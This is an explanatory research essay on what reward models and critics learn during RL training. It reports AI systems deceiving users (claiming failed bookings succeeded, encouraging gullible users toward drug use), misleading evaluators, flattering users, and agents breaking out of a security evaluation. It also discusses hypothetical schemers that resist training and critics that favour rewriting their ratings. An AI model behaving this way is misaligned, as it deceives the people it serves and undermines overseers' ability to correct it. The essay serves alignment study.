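*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing subtle about truth. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores to refusals to explain the health benefits of yogurt. A different scorer for the same objective penalised those refusals. The two scorers may have been trained on different data, so this is a weaker example of the same data supporting different functions.

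### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which a system that values useful means for their own sake does as badly as possible. In other cases, such a system might do the task as a person would. The fault in the paper's example lies in the reward function, which a critic would then learn to predict.

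The system moves between three states. In the common state it gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can either stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, gets a large reward M, and then returns to the common state. The designers want the highest possible average reward per step.

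Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. No policy earns more. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 per step.

A reward function might be correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20 = 5. A full round then yields 105 in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step. A system that maximises this faulty reward will stay there forever, and by the designers' measure it gets −1 at every step. Any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal, about a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, would have the same effect.

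Marklund and colleagues call this kind of fault conflation. A faulty reward function r̂ conflates reward r with value V to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here V is the value under the best policy, and β is above 0 and at most 1. If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 and the terminal goal's is about 99, because the instrumental goal leads directly to the terminal one. A β of 0.03 raises the instrumental goal's reward from −1 to 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9, which is enough to trap the system. The paper's first theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, traps the system once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

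A standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this fault, because it assumes that people compare two short pieces of behaviour only by adding up the rewards along the way. People also consider where each one leads. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes vegetables. Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that people add the value of the final state to the sum of the rewards.

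If people compare two single steps from the same state, the shared start cancels out, so they choose by the difference in value between the next states. The method records this as a difference in reward. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. In the example, this full conflation traps the system whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. Comparisons of longer pieces of behaviour instead produce a blend of reward and value.

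The example works because the system can visit one high-reward state only rarely, but can often visit another state that has high value and a reward well below average. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both kinds of state. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In 2018 experiments by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

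Marklund and colleagues have proved severe failure only in the three-state example, so they haven't shown that the trap occurs in general. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It might keep asking patients to wait a minute before washing and never ask them to wait longer, since a cured patient would stop coming. A company would soon notice and fix that, but the fix wouldn't address the next means to an end that the reward function rewarded too highly.

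The chatbot's ratings could have the same fault. Earlier, the raters gave a clarifying question 2 and the answer that followed it 9. Suppose they now give the question 8 because they expect it to lead to a good answer. With γ = 0.9, asking and then answering returns 8 + 0.9 × 9 = 16.1, and the user leaves satisfied. Asking questions endlessly returns 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80 if raters keep giving each one 8, and a critic that predicted this would be predicting the ratings correctly. In practice, raters would lose patience by about the third question, and the critic would learn that too. Raters are less likely to correct the fault when they are rewarding a means they rarely tire of, such as a user's trust.

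A critic can also overvalue instrumental goals when the rewards are correct. In the three-state example, the true values of the instrumental and terminal goals differ by only about 2, so a small error in the critic's estimates could make staying look as good as moving on. Continued training would correct the error, because staying brings a reward of −1 every time, but the error would remain if the designers had already frozen the critic.

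Designers can safely reward the means to a goal if they do it carefully. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. When future rewards aren't discounted, the bonus for a step is the new state's assigned value minus the old state's, so a system that stays in the same state gets no bonus. Ratings from people who simply like to see progress don't have this structure.

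### Other ways to sort the candidates

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris take a different approach in their behavioral selection model (December 2025). They ask which motivations would lead a system to behave, during training, in ways that cause those same motivations to survive into the finished system. Mallen's sequel, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), describes three main families:

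- Fitness-seekers want to influence the finished system's behaviour, or want something that leads closely to such influence, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else, and seek that influence because it will help them get it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

Kokotajlo's list, written for an imagined future AI called Agent-3, has six categories: the written specification, the developers' intentions, an unintended version of either, reward, proxies (including goals that are useful for almost anything, such as acquiring resources), and everything else. The three classifications correspond only roughly.

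| Candidate for the critic | Behavioral selection model | Kokotajlo's list |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty or helpfulness itself | No family of its own | Written specification or developers' intentions |
| The rater's belief or approval | Close to fitness-seeking | Reward, or an unintended version of the specification |
| The reward signal itself | Fitness-seeker | Reward |
| Surface features | Part of a kludge | Proxies |
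| Useful means valued as ends | Part of a kludge | Proxies |
| A mixture of patterns | Kludge | A compromise between several goals |
| Prediction that serves another goal | Schemer | Everything else |

The most noticeable gap in the behavioral selection model is that none of its three families covers the intended values. This is because the families are motivations that produce the most strongly selected behaviour, and an honest system doesn't produce that behaviour when raters reward a falsehood. Mallen doesn't claim that the families are exhaustive, and notes that some training techniques can make well-intentioned motivations produce behaviour that is selected almost as strongly.

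The behavioral selection model also concerns whatever drives a system's behaviour, and training selects behaviour that earns reward. A critic, however, is changed by training when its estimate is wrong, whether the reward was high or low. This difference matters for one type of fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, which would give up reward to keep its influence over the system. A critic that scored plans by how much influence they preserved would mispredict the ratings whenever influence and reward conflicted, and training would correct it. For a model trained with GRPO, which has no critic, the behavioral selection model is the better guide.

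Mallen also distinguishes a system that values the total reward for an episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward, from a return-seeker, which values only the return that follows its current action. A critic estimates the return, so a critic that values reward itself is a return-seeker. The two systems behave alike if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. With γ = 0.7, a return-seeker prefers a reward of 4 now to a reward of 5 at the next step, which is discounted to 3.5, while a system that values the episode's total prefers the 5.

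Schemers are harder to imagine inside a critic, because a component that only outputs scores would need its own goal and would have to represent that inaccurate scores lead training to change it. This is more plausible for a large language model that plans and scores with the same network. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* also distinguishes schemers from systems that seek reward on the episode, and he regards schemers as the most frightening kind.

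Even that boundary is unclear. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post, considers systems that want reward for every copy of themselves, in future episodes as well as the current one. Such a system might accept less reward now to prevent training from changing it, which makes it essentially a schemer that seeks more reward. Among reward-seekers in the near future, the post tentatively assigns 55% to those that care only about the current episode and 45% to the rest.

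*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that all of these families can behave identically in training. Their behavior diverges when new options become available. A capable reward-seeking system will look for new ways to get reward, including unanticipated ones, while a kludge tuned to the training situations is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. According to the post, the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motivations, which might matter more than anything in training.

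The chatbot's raters would probably work from written guidelines, which can differ from what the designers meant. Kokotajlo's list separates the two, while a single row for honesty and helpfulness combines them. If the guidelines require honesty but don't mention misleading statements that are literally true, a critic could learn the guidelines perfectly and still miss the intended value.

Kokotajlo also describes two kinds of mixture. In a weighted compromise, the system trades off several goals against each other. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal under some condition and another goal otherwise, as the network in the maze did. The if-else kind is more worrying for a forecaster because tests can miss it. If a critic gave some weight to flattery everywhere, this would probably show in ordinary conversations, but a critic that gave high scores to honesty when raters could check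 the facts, and to flattery when they couldn't, would look honest in every test with a checkable answer.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3. Their estimates were 50%, 5% and 20% for reward, and 50%, 80% and 50% for proxies. Although they used the same list of goals, their estimates for reward differed by up to a factor of ten. Each person's probabilities can add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals.

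Byrnes focuses more on how long reward keeps reshaping the learned goal than on what that goal is. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that if reward keeps closely shaping a system's desires, the main danger is specification gaming, where the system gets reward in ways the designers didn't intend. If the shaping stops earlier, the main dangers are that the desires depend on accidents of training history or extend to new concepts in unwanted ways. On this view, the chatbot's designers can't avoid both kinds of danger just by training longer or stopping sooner. Longer training would favour whichever candidates predict the ratings most accurately, including the mistaken ratings.

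## Which candidates predict the reward best

Honesty and the rater's belief fitted the ratings of easy questions equally well, because the raters made no mistakes on them. Real raters do make mistakes, and when they do, honesty predicts the opposite of the rating they give. Training should therefore favour whichever candidate also predicts the mistaken ratings.

### Honesty against the rater's belief

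Skade starts with how the chatbot's critic could come to value honesty. The critic would need to compare each message with the world model's beliefs. The world model probably makes that comparison already, since it helps predict the user's reply, so the critic can read the result and lower the score of any message that contradicts those beliefs. Raters give lower ratings to messages with falsehoods they notice, so this critic would predict ratings better than one that ignored truth.

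Raters miss some falsehoods, and they sometimes mark down a true statement because they think it is false. Each of these ratings weakens the honesty rule. The world model probably also compares the message with the rater's beliefs. A critic that uses this comparison predicts the reward as well as the honest critic when the rater is right, and better when the rater is wrong. The two comparisons seem about equally complex. Skade concludes that the rater-belief rule would displace the honesty rule, if the honesty rule formed at all.

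Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers, giving +1 to each answer they believe and −1 to each one they don't. The critic has to predict only that rating.

| Answers | Number | Reward | Honesty critic | Rater-belief critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 850 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False and caught | 100 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False but believed | 30 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| True but disbelieved | 20 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

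The honesty critic is off by 2 on 50 of the 1,000 answers, so its mean squared error is 50 × 2²/1,000 = 0.20. The rater-belief critic's error is 0.

Fixing the outputs at +1 and −1 puts the honesty critic at a slight disadvantage, because it could lower its error by giving scores in between. The average reward is 830/870, or about 0.95, for a true answer and −70/130, or about −0.54, for a false one. An honesty critic that gave those scores would have an error of 0.17, so most of the gap between it and the rater-belief critic would remain. More accurate raters would reduce the error far more. If they made only 5 mistakes in 1,000, the honesty critic's error at fixed outputs would fall to 0.02, only slightly higher than the rater-belief critic's.

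The argument holds only if the raters' mistakes are predictable. If the 50 wrong ratings came from people clicking the wrong button at random, no critic could predict them from its input, and the rater-belief critic would have no advantage. Honesty predicts the reward less well only because people err in regular ways, such as trusting a confident tone.

Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't help either. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, the honesty critic's error is still 0.20. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about flattery. Agreement with the user tends to go along with perceived quality, and the paper argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem because it lies in the structure of the signal. That is right for a bias that all the raters share, but it seems too strong for preference data in general, which also includes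 comparisons made by better-informed people.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu drew much the same contrast in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The designers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

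One reporter that would fit this training is a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows. Another is a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the cameras would conclude. If a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

When every training label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator fit equally well. A few wrong labels are enough to make the human simulator fit better. The chatbot's critic has some wrong labels from the start, because the people who rate the chatbot's answers during training also rate answers they can't check.

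### Models trained on fallible feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something like this happens to real models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. Their model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right.

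One version of the model trained with PPO on a reward model built from a public site where users compare chatbots. Its accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. In a second task, students had ten minutes to check a program, and they accepted wrong programs 29.6% of the time before the model's training and 47.9% after. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less.

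The programming task also allows a direct comparison between candidates. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Passing those two tests predicted an evaluator's verdict better than real correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and nearly as well as another person's verdict did (0.63).

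The training results are now in serious doubt. In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected the bugs for one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They describe this counter-evidence as partial, so they haven't shown that the effect is absent. Still, the rise in approval is weak evidence until somebody repeats the study with working code. The correlations are more reliable because they concern how people judge programs, but the proxy's lead could have been exaggerated if some of those programs came from the model trained on simple tests.

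Carroll takes the general danger seriously. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-tuned model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users reacted badly when told about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

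In another setting, people asked a chatbot therapist about harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. The researchers made only 2% of the users gullible, meaning they would reward encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It learned this even though a critic that always valued sensible advice would have mispredicted the ratings of only one user in fifty. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the targeted behaviour.

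The experiment has two limitations here. The training method used no critic, so we know only what behaviour the ratings selected. And the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate, so we can't infer from the results how many real users would reward the same things. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer, though it can still learn the mistakes raters share. Chandna and colleagues also treat feedback from paid raters as importantly different from feedback from users.

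A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, this isn't a controlled test of user feedback, but it happened in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

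When should we expect feedback to make flattery more common? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find that the answer depends on a simple gap between averages. In the usual idealised version of this training, the optimiser multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × score) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The constant β sets how hard the training pushes. For small β, the share of replies that agree with the user changes by about

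β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of other replies)

where p is the share that agreed before. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, the model agrees with it in 30% of its drafts, and the reward model scores those drafts 0.2 higher on average. At β = 1, agreement rises by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, or four percentage points. The model doesn't need to discover flattery as a strategy. It is enough that some drafts already agree with the user and that the scores lean slightly their way.

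Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of replies that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. The penalty would not remove any flattery the model had before this stage. The method also depends on recognising which replies endorse the user's belief, which is easy when the belief is "the earth is flat" but harder when the user shares a business plan.

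### From the rater's belief to the reward itself

In the 1,000 answers, a critic that values the recorded reward also has an error of 0, because the record always matches the rater's belief. Does training push the critic from valuing the rater's belief to valuing the record?

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the best-known argument that training an agent with reward doesn't by itself make it want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. But no press has ever strengthened a plan to seize the button, so understanding the button doesn't by itself make the robot want to press it.

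Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He is answering the common argument that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that want it. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but people mostly don't care about that for its own sake.

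Turner limited the essay to methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a learned model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, includes the objection that such a method might produce a network that plans, and that its plans might aim at reward. In the same discussion, Seth Herd argues that people plan with learned models when they make important decisions, so Turner's claim doesn't cover them. He expects the AI systems most worth worrying about to plan this way too, and to pursue reward even more than people do unless their builders take great care.

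Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. Language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may well have such thoughts already. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

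Turner also thinks that people too readily count cheating as evidence that a model seeks reward. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to do the task, but it may not be pursuing the reward number. His proposed test is whether a system reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 grew more sensitive to what a grader supposedly rewards, which is stronger evidence than ordinary cheating but doesn't meet this standard. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which had broken out of a security evaluation seemed mainly focused on how its scorer worked, which is suggestive at most.

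Byrnes and Turner largely agree about things the system has never tried, though they can sound like opposites. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, by Byrnes, holds that learning steadily pushes the value function towards predicting reward. But Byrnes also imagines an agent that gets reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. It might take control of the button, but it needn't want to break open the wall and join the wires behind it, just as Skade doesn't crave untried heroin.

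Byrnes and Turner disagree about which experiences training will contain. Byrnes expects a system to break rules in small ways that nobody notices. The reward arrives as usual, the critic learns that undetected rule-breaking turns out well, and larger violations begin to look attractive. Turner expects a system to acquire other values first, and then to avoid experiences that would replace them. Byrnes accepts that this is possible, and says that he has always avoided cigarettes so as not to get addicted. But he points out that a system with bad values could keep them in the same way.

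The chatbot's training data include 30 falsehoods that raters believed, and each brought a reward. Turner's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that a critic would learn to value being believed. It gives more reason to doubt that a critic would learn to value the recorded number, because the number matches the rater's belief in all 1,000 answers.

The rater-belief critic and a critic that predicts the recorded number might eventually differ in accuracy. Suppose a software fault reverses two of the 1,000 ratings, and the world model can tell when the fault is about to occur. The rater-belief critic's error rises to 2 × 2²/1,000 = 0.008, while the recorded-number critic's error stays at 0. This advantage is 25 times smaller than the rater-belief critic's advantage over honesty. On accuracy alone, then, training strongly favours the rater's belief over honesty but only slightly favours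 the recorded number over the rater's belief.

Training can still produce a candidate that is barely favoured. For example, a critic might happen to rely from early in training on the world model's prediction of the recorded number. It would then favour rewriting the ratings database, and nothing in the data would have corrected it.

### Stopping before the critic learns the mistakes

If long training teaches the critic the raters' mistakes, the designers could try stopping early. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2020 that a system might first learn something close to the intended values and only later the details of how people collected the data. Byrnes doubts that learning would happen in that order. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the other person gets annoyed as soon as the system is caught.

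A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 if the rater believes the answer and −1 otherwise. The critic's score is

score = w₁t + w₂b

Both weights start at 0. Each update multiplies the critic's error by the feature for each answer, averages the products over all 1,000 answers, and changes the weight by 0.1 times that average. The weights develop as follows with 50 rater mistakes and then with 5.

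| Updates | Truth, 50 mistakes | Belief, 50 mistakes | Truth, 5 mistakes | Belief, 5 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The critic first learns that answers that are both true and believed are good, and it gives the two features about equal weight. The weight on truth then gradually shrinks toward zero because of the rarer answers on which the features disagree. With a tenth as many mistakes, the process takes ten times as long but has the same result.

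The weight on belief is larger from the first update, which moves it to 0.10 and the weight on truth to 0.09. Stopping early would therefore give a critic that scores an unpopular truth almost as high as a popular falsehood, but never higher. In this example, early stopping can produce a critic that ranks the truth higher only if the critic started that way. If it started with a weight of 1 on truth and 0 on belief, it would rank the truth higher for about 69 updates with 50 mistakes, and for about 690 updates with 5 mistakes.

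Byrnes also thinks that halting all updates at a fixed time is too crude, and that it would be better to block only some of them. Designers might find a concept such as human flourishing inside the system, attach a high score to it, and prevent later updates from outweighing it. He thinks human compassion works in a related way. The relevant part of the brain updates only when other people are in front of us, so we learn then what their suffering is like, and we don't unlearn it when we profit at the expense of somebody far away.

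An equivalent rule for the chatbot would let ratings change the critic only on questions where the raters can reliably check the answer. This would remove the 50 mistakes from the data, and so remove the pressure against honesty. It wouldn't add any pressure in favour of honesty, since the honesty critic and the rater-belief critic both have an error of 0 on checkable questions.

Stopping training early also makes a critic's values harder to predict. Studying what the reward process would score highly reveals a lot about a critic that fits the reward closely, but much less about one whose values still depend on accidents of its training.

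### Scalable oversight

The other remedy is to improve the ratings. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. For example, an assistant might search the chatbot's answers for errors, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question in front of the rater.

No world model predicts the rater's beliefs perfectly. If the critic had one that did, reducing the mistakes from 50 to 5 would seem only to delay the outcome. Suppose instead that its world model misjudges what the rater will believe on a few answers in every 1,000, with the errors spread evenly across all kinds of answers. The critic then has two imperfect predictors of the rating, and after long training it uses both.

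| Rater's mistakes about the truth, per 1,000 | World model's mistakes about the rater, per 1,000 | Final weight on truth | Final weight on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The critic scores an unpopular truth above a popular falsehood when the rater is wrong about the truth less often than the system is wrong about the rater. This happens in the third row, and it is a much better outcome than Skade's argument would suggest. In the last row, the system understands its raters ten times better, and the critic no longer scores the truth higher. Skade expects this change because a more capable AI would have a more detailed picture of the people who judge it.

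Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate as a form of oversight in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Human judges who couldn't see the passage answered correctly 60% of the time on their own and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models. Their error rate fell from 40% to 12%, a large improvement but closer to threefold than tenfold. The debating models also hadn't been trained for long against those judges.

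Williams and colleagues give a less encouraging example. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour in several settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o-mini often missed this. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm.

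For the critic, a rater with an AI assistant is just a different rater with different blind spots. The human simulator in the Alignment Research Center's example can simulate a person with an assistant just as it simulates a person without one. The assistant still helps if the combined blind spots are smaller and harder to predict, which may well be the case when the system is not much more capable than its overseers.

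When the ratings are that good, the candidates' accuracy has little effect on which one a network learns. With 5 mistakes in 1,000, the honesty critic's error is only 0.02 worse than the rater-belief critic's, so a slight difference in how easily a network learns each comparison could matter more.

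## Which candidates a neural network learns most easily

Researchers often say that networks prefer simple functions, but people use "simple" in at least three senses, and a function can be simple in one sense and complicated in another. So although honesty seems simple, a critic may not easily learn to value it, even when raters make few mistakes.

### Short to say, short to program, easy to learn

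The length of a candidate's description in English doesn't show how easily a neural network will learn it. "Be honest" is two words long, and "say what the rater would believe after three minutes of checking" is eleven. But English has a short word for honesty because people often need one, and it can be short because listeners already know what it means. A critic that starts with random weights has none of that knowledge.

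Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) describes a similar mistake about evolution. Before 1966, some biologists expected predators to limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael Wade later bred insects in the laboratory under the extreme conditions that selection between groups requires. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. This also keeps a population down, but it hadn't occurred to the biologists, because people think first of solutions they would like. Natural selection has no such preference, and Yudkowsky thinks restrained breeding and cannibalism were about equally simple as mutations.

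*Anthropomorphic Optimism* is useful only as a warning when applied to learned critics. Designers think of honesty first, but that is evidence only about the designers, not about what gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error) will find first. The essay doesn't offer a better way to predict that.

Computer scientists have a more precise measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff built an idealised theory of prediction in which a program's starting probability falls exponentially with its length. But as *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out, the length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for "what the rater believes", the rater-belief critic is one instruction long. Switching languages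 adds at most the length of a translator between them, which can reverse the order of two candidates whose programs differ by ten bits but hardly matters if they differ by a million.

Training produces whatever a particular network can easily learn with its inputs and optimiser, which doesn't depend directly on either of these lengths. For example, if the chatbot's world model already compares each draft with the rater's beliefs, the critic may need only a few weights to use the result, even if the comparison itself would take a very long program.

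The claim that networks tend to learn simple functions risks being circular. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor favours simplicity in some sense. The claim is therefore informative only if we can measure simplicity without first looking at what networks learn.

### What random weights compute

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. The parameter-function map maps each setting to the function it computes. If far more settings produce simple functions than complex ones, a search through the settings will tend to find simple functions, even if the search procedure isn't designed to favor them.

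A single artificial neuron already shows a weak version of this. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and answers "yes" when

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

There are four possible inputs and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If we draw b, w₁ and w₂ at random from the same bell curve centred on 0, the functions have these probabilities.

| What the function does | Number of such functions | Probability of each |
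|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer whatever the inputs | 2 | 10.8% |
| Depends on one input and ignores the other | 4 | 10.8% |
| Gives one answer for a single combination of inputs and the opposite answer for the rest | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the two inputs match | 2 | 0% |

The three numbers come from the same bell curve, yet a function that uses at most one input is about two and a half times as likely as one that uses both. This is because one of the numbers is often larger in size than the other two combined, and it then determines the answer by itself.

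Valle-Pérez and colleagues apply a result from algorithmic information theory to deep networks. If a map is simple to describe and favours some outputs over others, the probability of an output with complexity K is at most about 2^(−aK − b), where a and b are constants that depend on the map. The result describes the form such a bias would take but doesn't prove that any given map has one. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that many kinds of deep network should have one.

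Chris Mingard and colleagues continued this work in 2025 with networks that compute yes-or-no functions of binary inputs. *Solomonoff induction* reports that networks with randomly drawn weights were more likely to compute functions with short descriptions, and that the method of drawing the weights made little difference. The researchers suggest that networks generalise well because the patterns in real data are also mostly simple.

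This evidence comes from random, untrained weights, so it would matter little if training overrode the bias. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, summarises an earlier test by Mingard's group. For each of many functions, the group compared the probability that gradient descent arrives at it with the probability that randomly drawn weights produce it, counting only draws that fit the data. The two probabilities were fairly close. The optimiser apparently contributes to the preference, but much of it is already present in the map from weights to functions.

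Many training methods penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that this penalty alone strongly favours functions with short programs. Program length may therefore be a reasonable rough guide to which of two candidates a network learns more easily when their lengths differ enormously, but it wouldn't help much in comparing truth and belief.

The simpler candidate is not necessarily the one designers want. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), older learning theory measured the simplicity of a whole class of models and proved that a learner confined to a simple class would generalise. Newer accounts measure the simplicity of an individual model, and no comparable proof exists for them. A preference for simplicity helps when it suits the task. The paper cites work finding that networks with the most common kind of artificial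 neuron have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for data in tables. Nobody has shown which of these cases human ratings resemble.

### Smooth patterns and shortcuts

Gradient descent also learns some patterns sooner than others. In the earlier calculation with weights on truth and belief, for example, raters made 50 mistakes, so truth and belief agreed on 950 of the 1,000 answers. As a result, each update removed 19% of the error in the two weights' sum but only 1% of the error in their difference.

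Wide neural networks behave similarly. Their error divides into patterns that shrink at different rates during training. Smooth patterns, whose values change little between similar inputs, usually shrink fastest. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit a sum of slow and fast waves, and the networks learned the slow waves first.

This seems to count against any candidate that has to change its scores abruptly. For example, a critic that rewards honesty when raters can check the facts and flattery when they can't must give two nearly identical drafts very different scores. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, uses the same reasoning against schemers, which would have to change their behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs of a real opportunity.

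The argument is weaker than it looks, because smoothness only forces similar scores on drafts that are close together in the critic's input space. If the world model represents "nobody can check this" as a large, distinct activation, the two drafts are far apart in that space even if their text is nearly identical, and a smooth function can easily give them different scores.

Networks also tend to rely on shortcuts, which are features that are easy to extract and usually accompany the right answer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that has to tell water birds from land birds. Most photographs of water birds have water in the background, so the network can do well by looking for water, but it then misclassifies a duck on a lawn. The chatbot's critic will probably rely on a similar shortcut, praise words in the user's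 predicted reply, before it learns anything about truth.

### What is different about critics

Most of this evidence comes from supervised learning, where the targets stay fixed during training. In temporal-difference learning, a critic's targets depend partly on its own estimates, so they change as it learns.

In the three-state chain, the true values are 8.1, 9 and 10, which rise gently towards the reward. A critic that waits for the episode to end trains on those values from the start. A temporal-difference critic whose estimates are all 0 trains first on targets of 0, 0 and 10, so it has to fit a sudden jump between neighbouring states that the true values don't have. The jump disappears only as value spreads back to the earlier states.

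Clare Lyle and colleagues show in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that temporal-difference learning pushes a network to fit the jagged parts of a value function early, which makes it generalise less between states. In games with frequent rewards, their trained critics generalised between states even less than networks with random weights did. A network that has learned to treat neighbouring states separately may be more likely to learn many narrow rules than one broad concept. If so, temporal-difference training makes a critic more likely than an ordinary classifier to learn the mixture of patterns.

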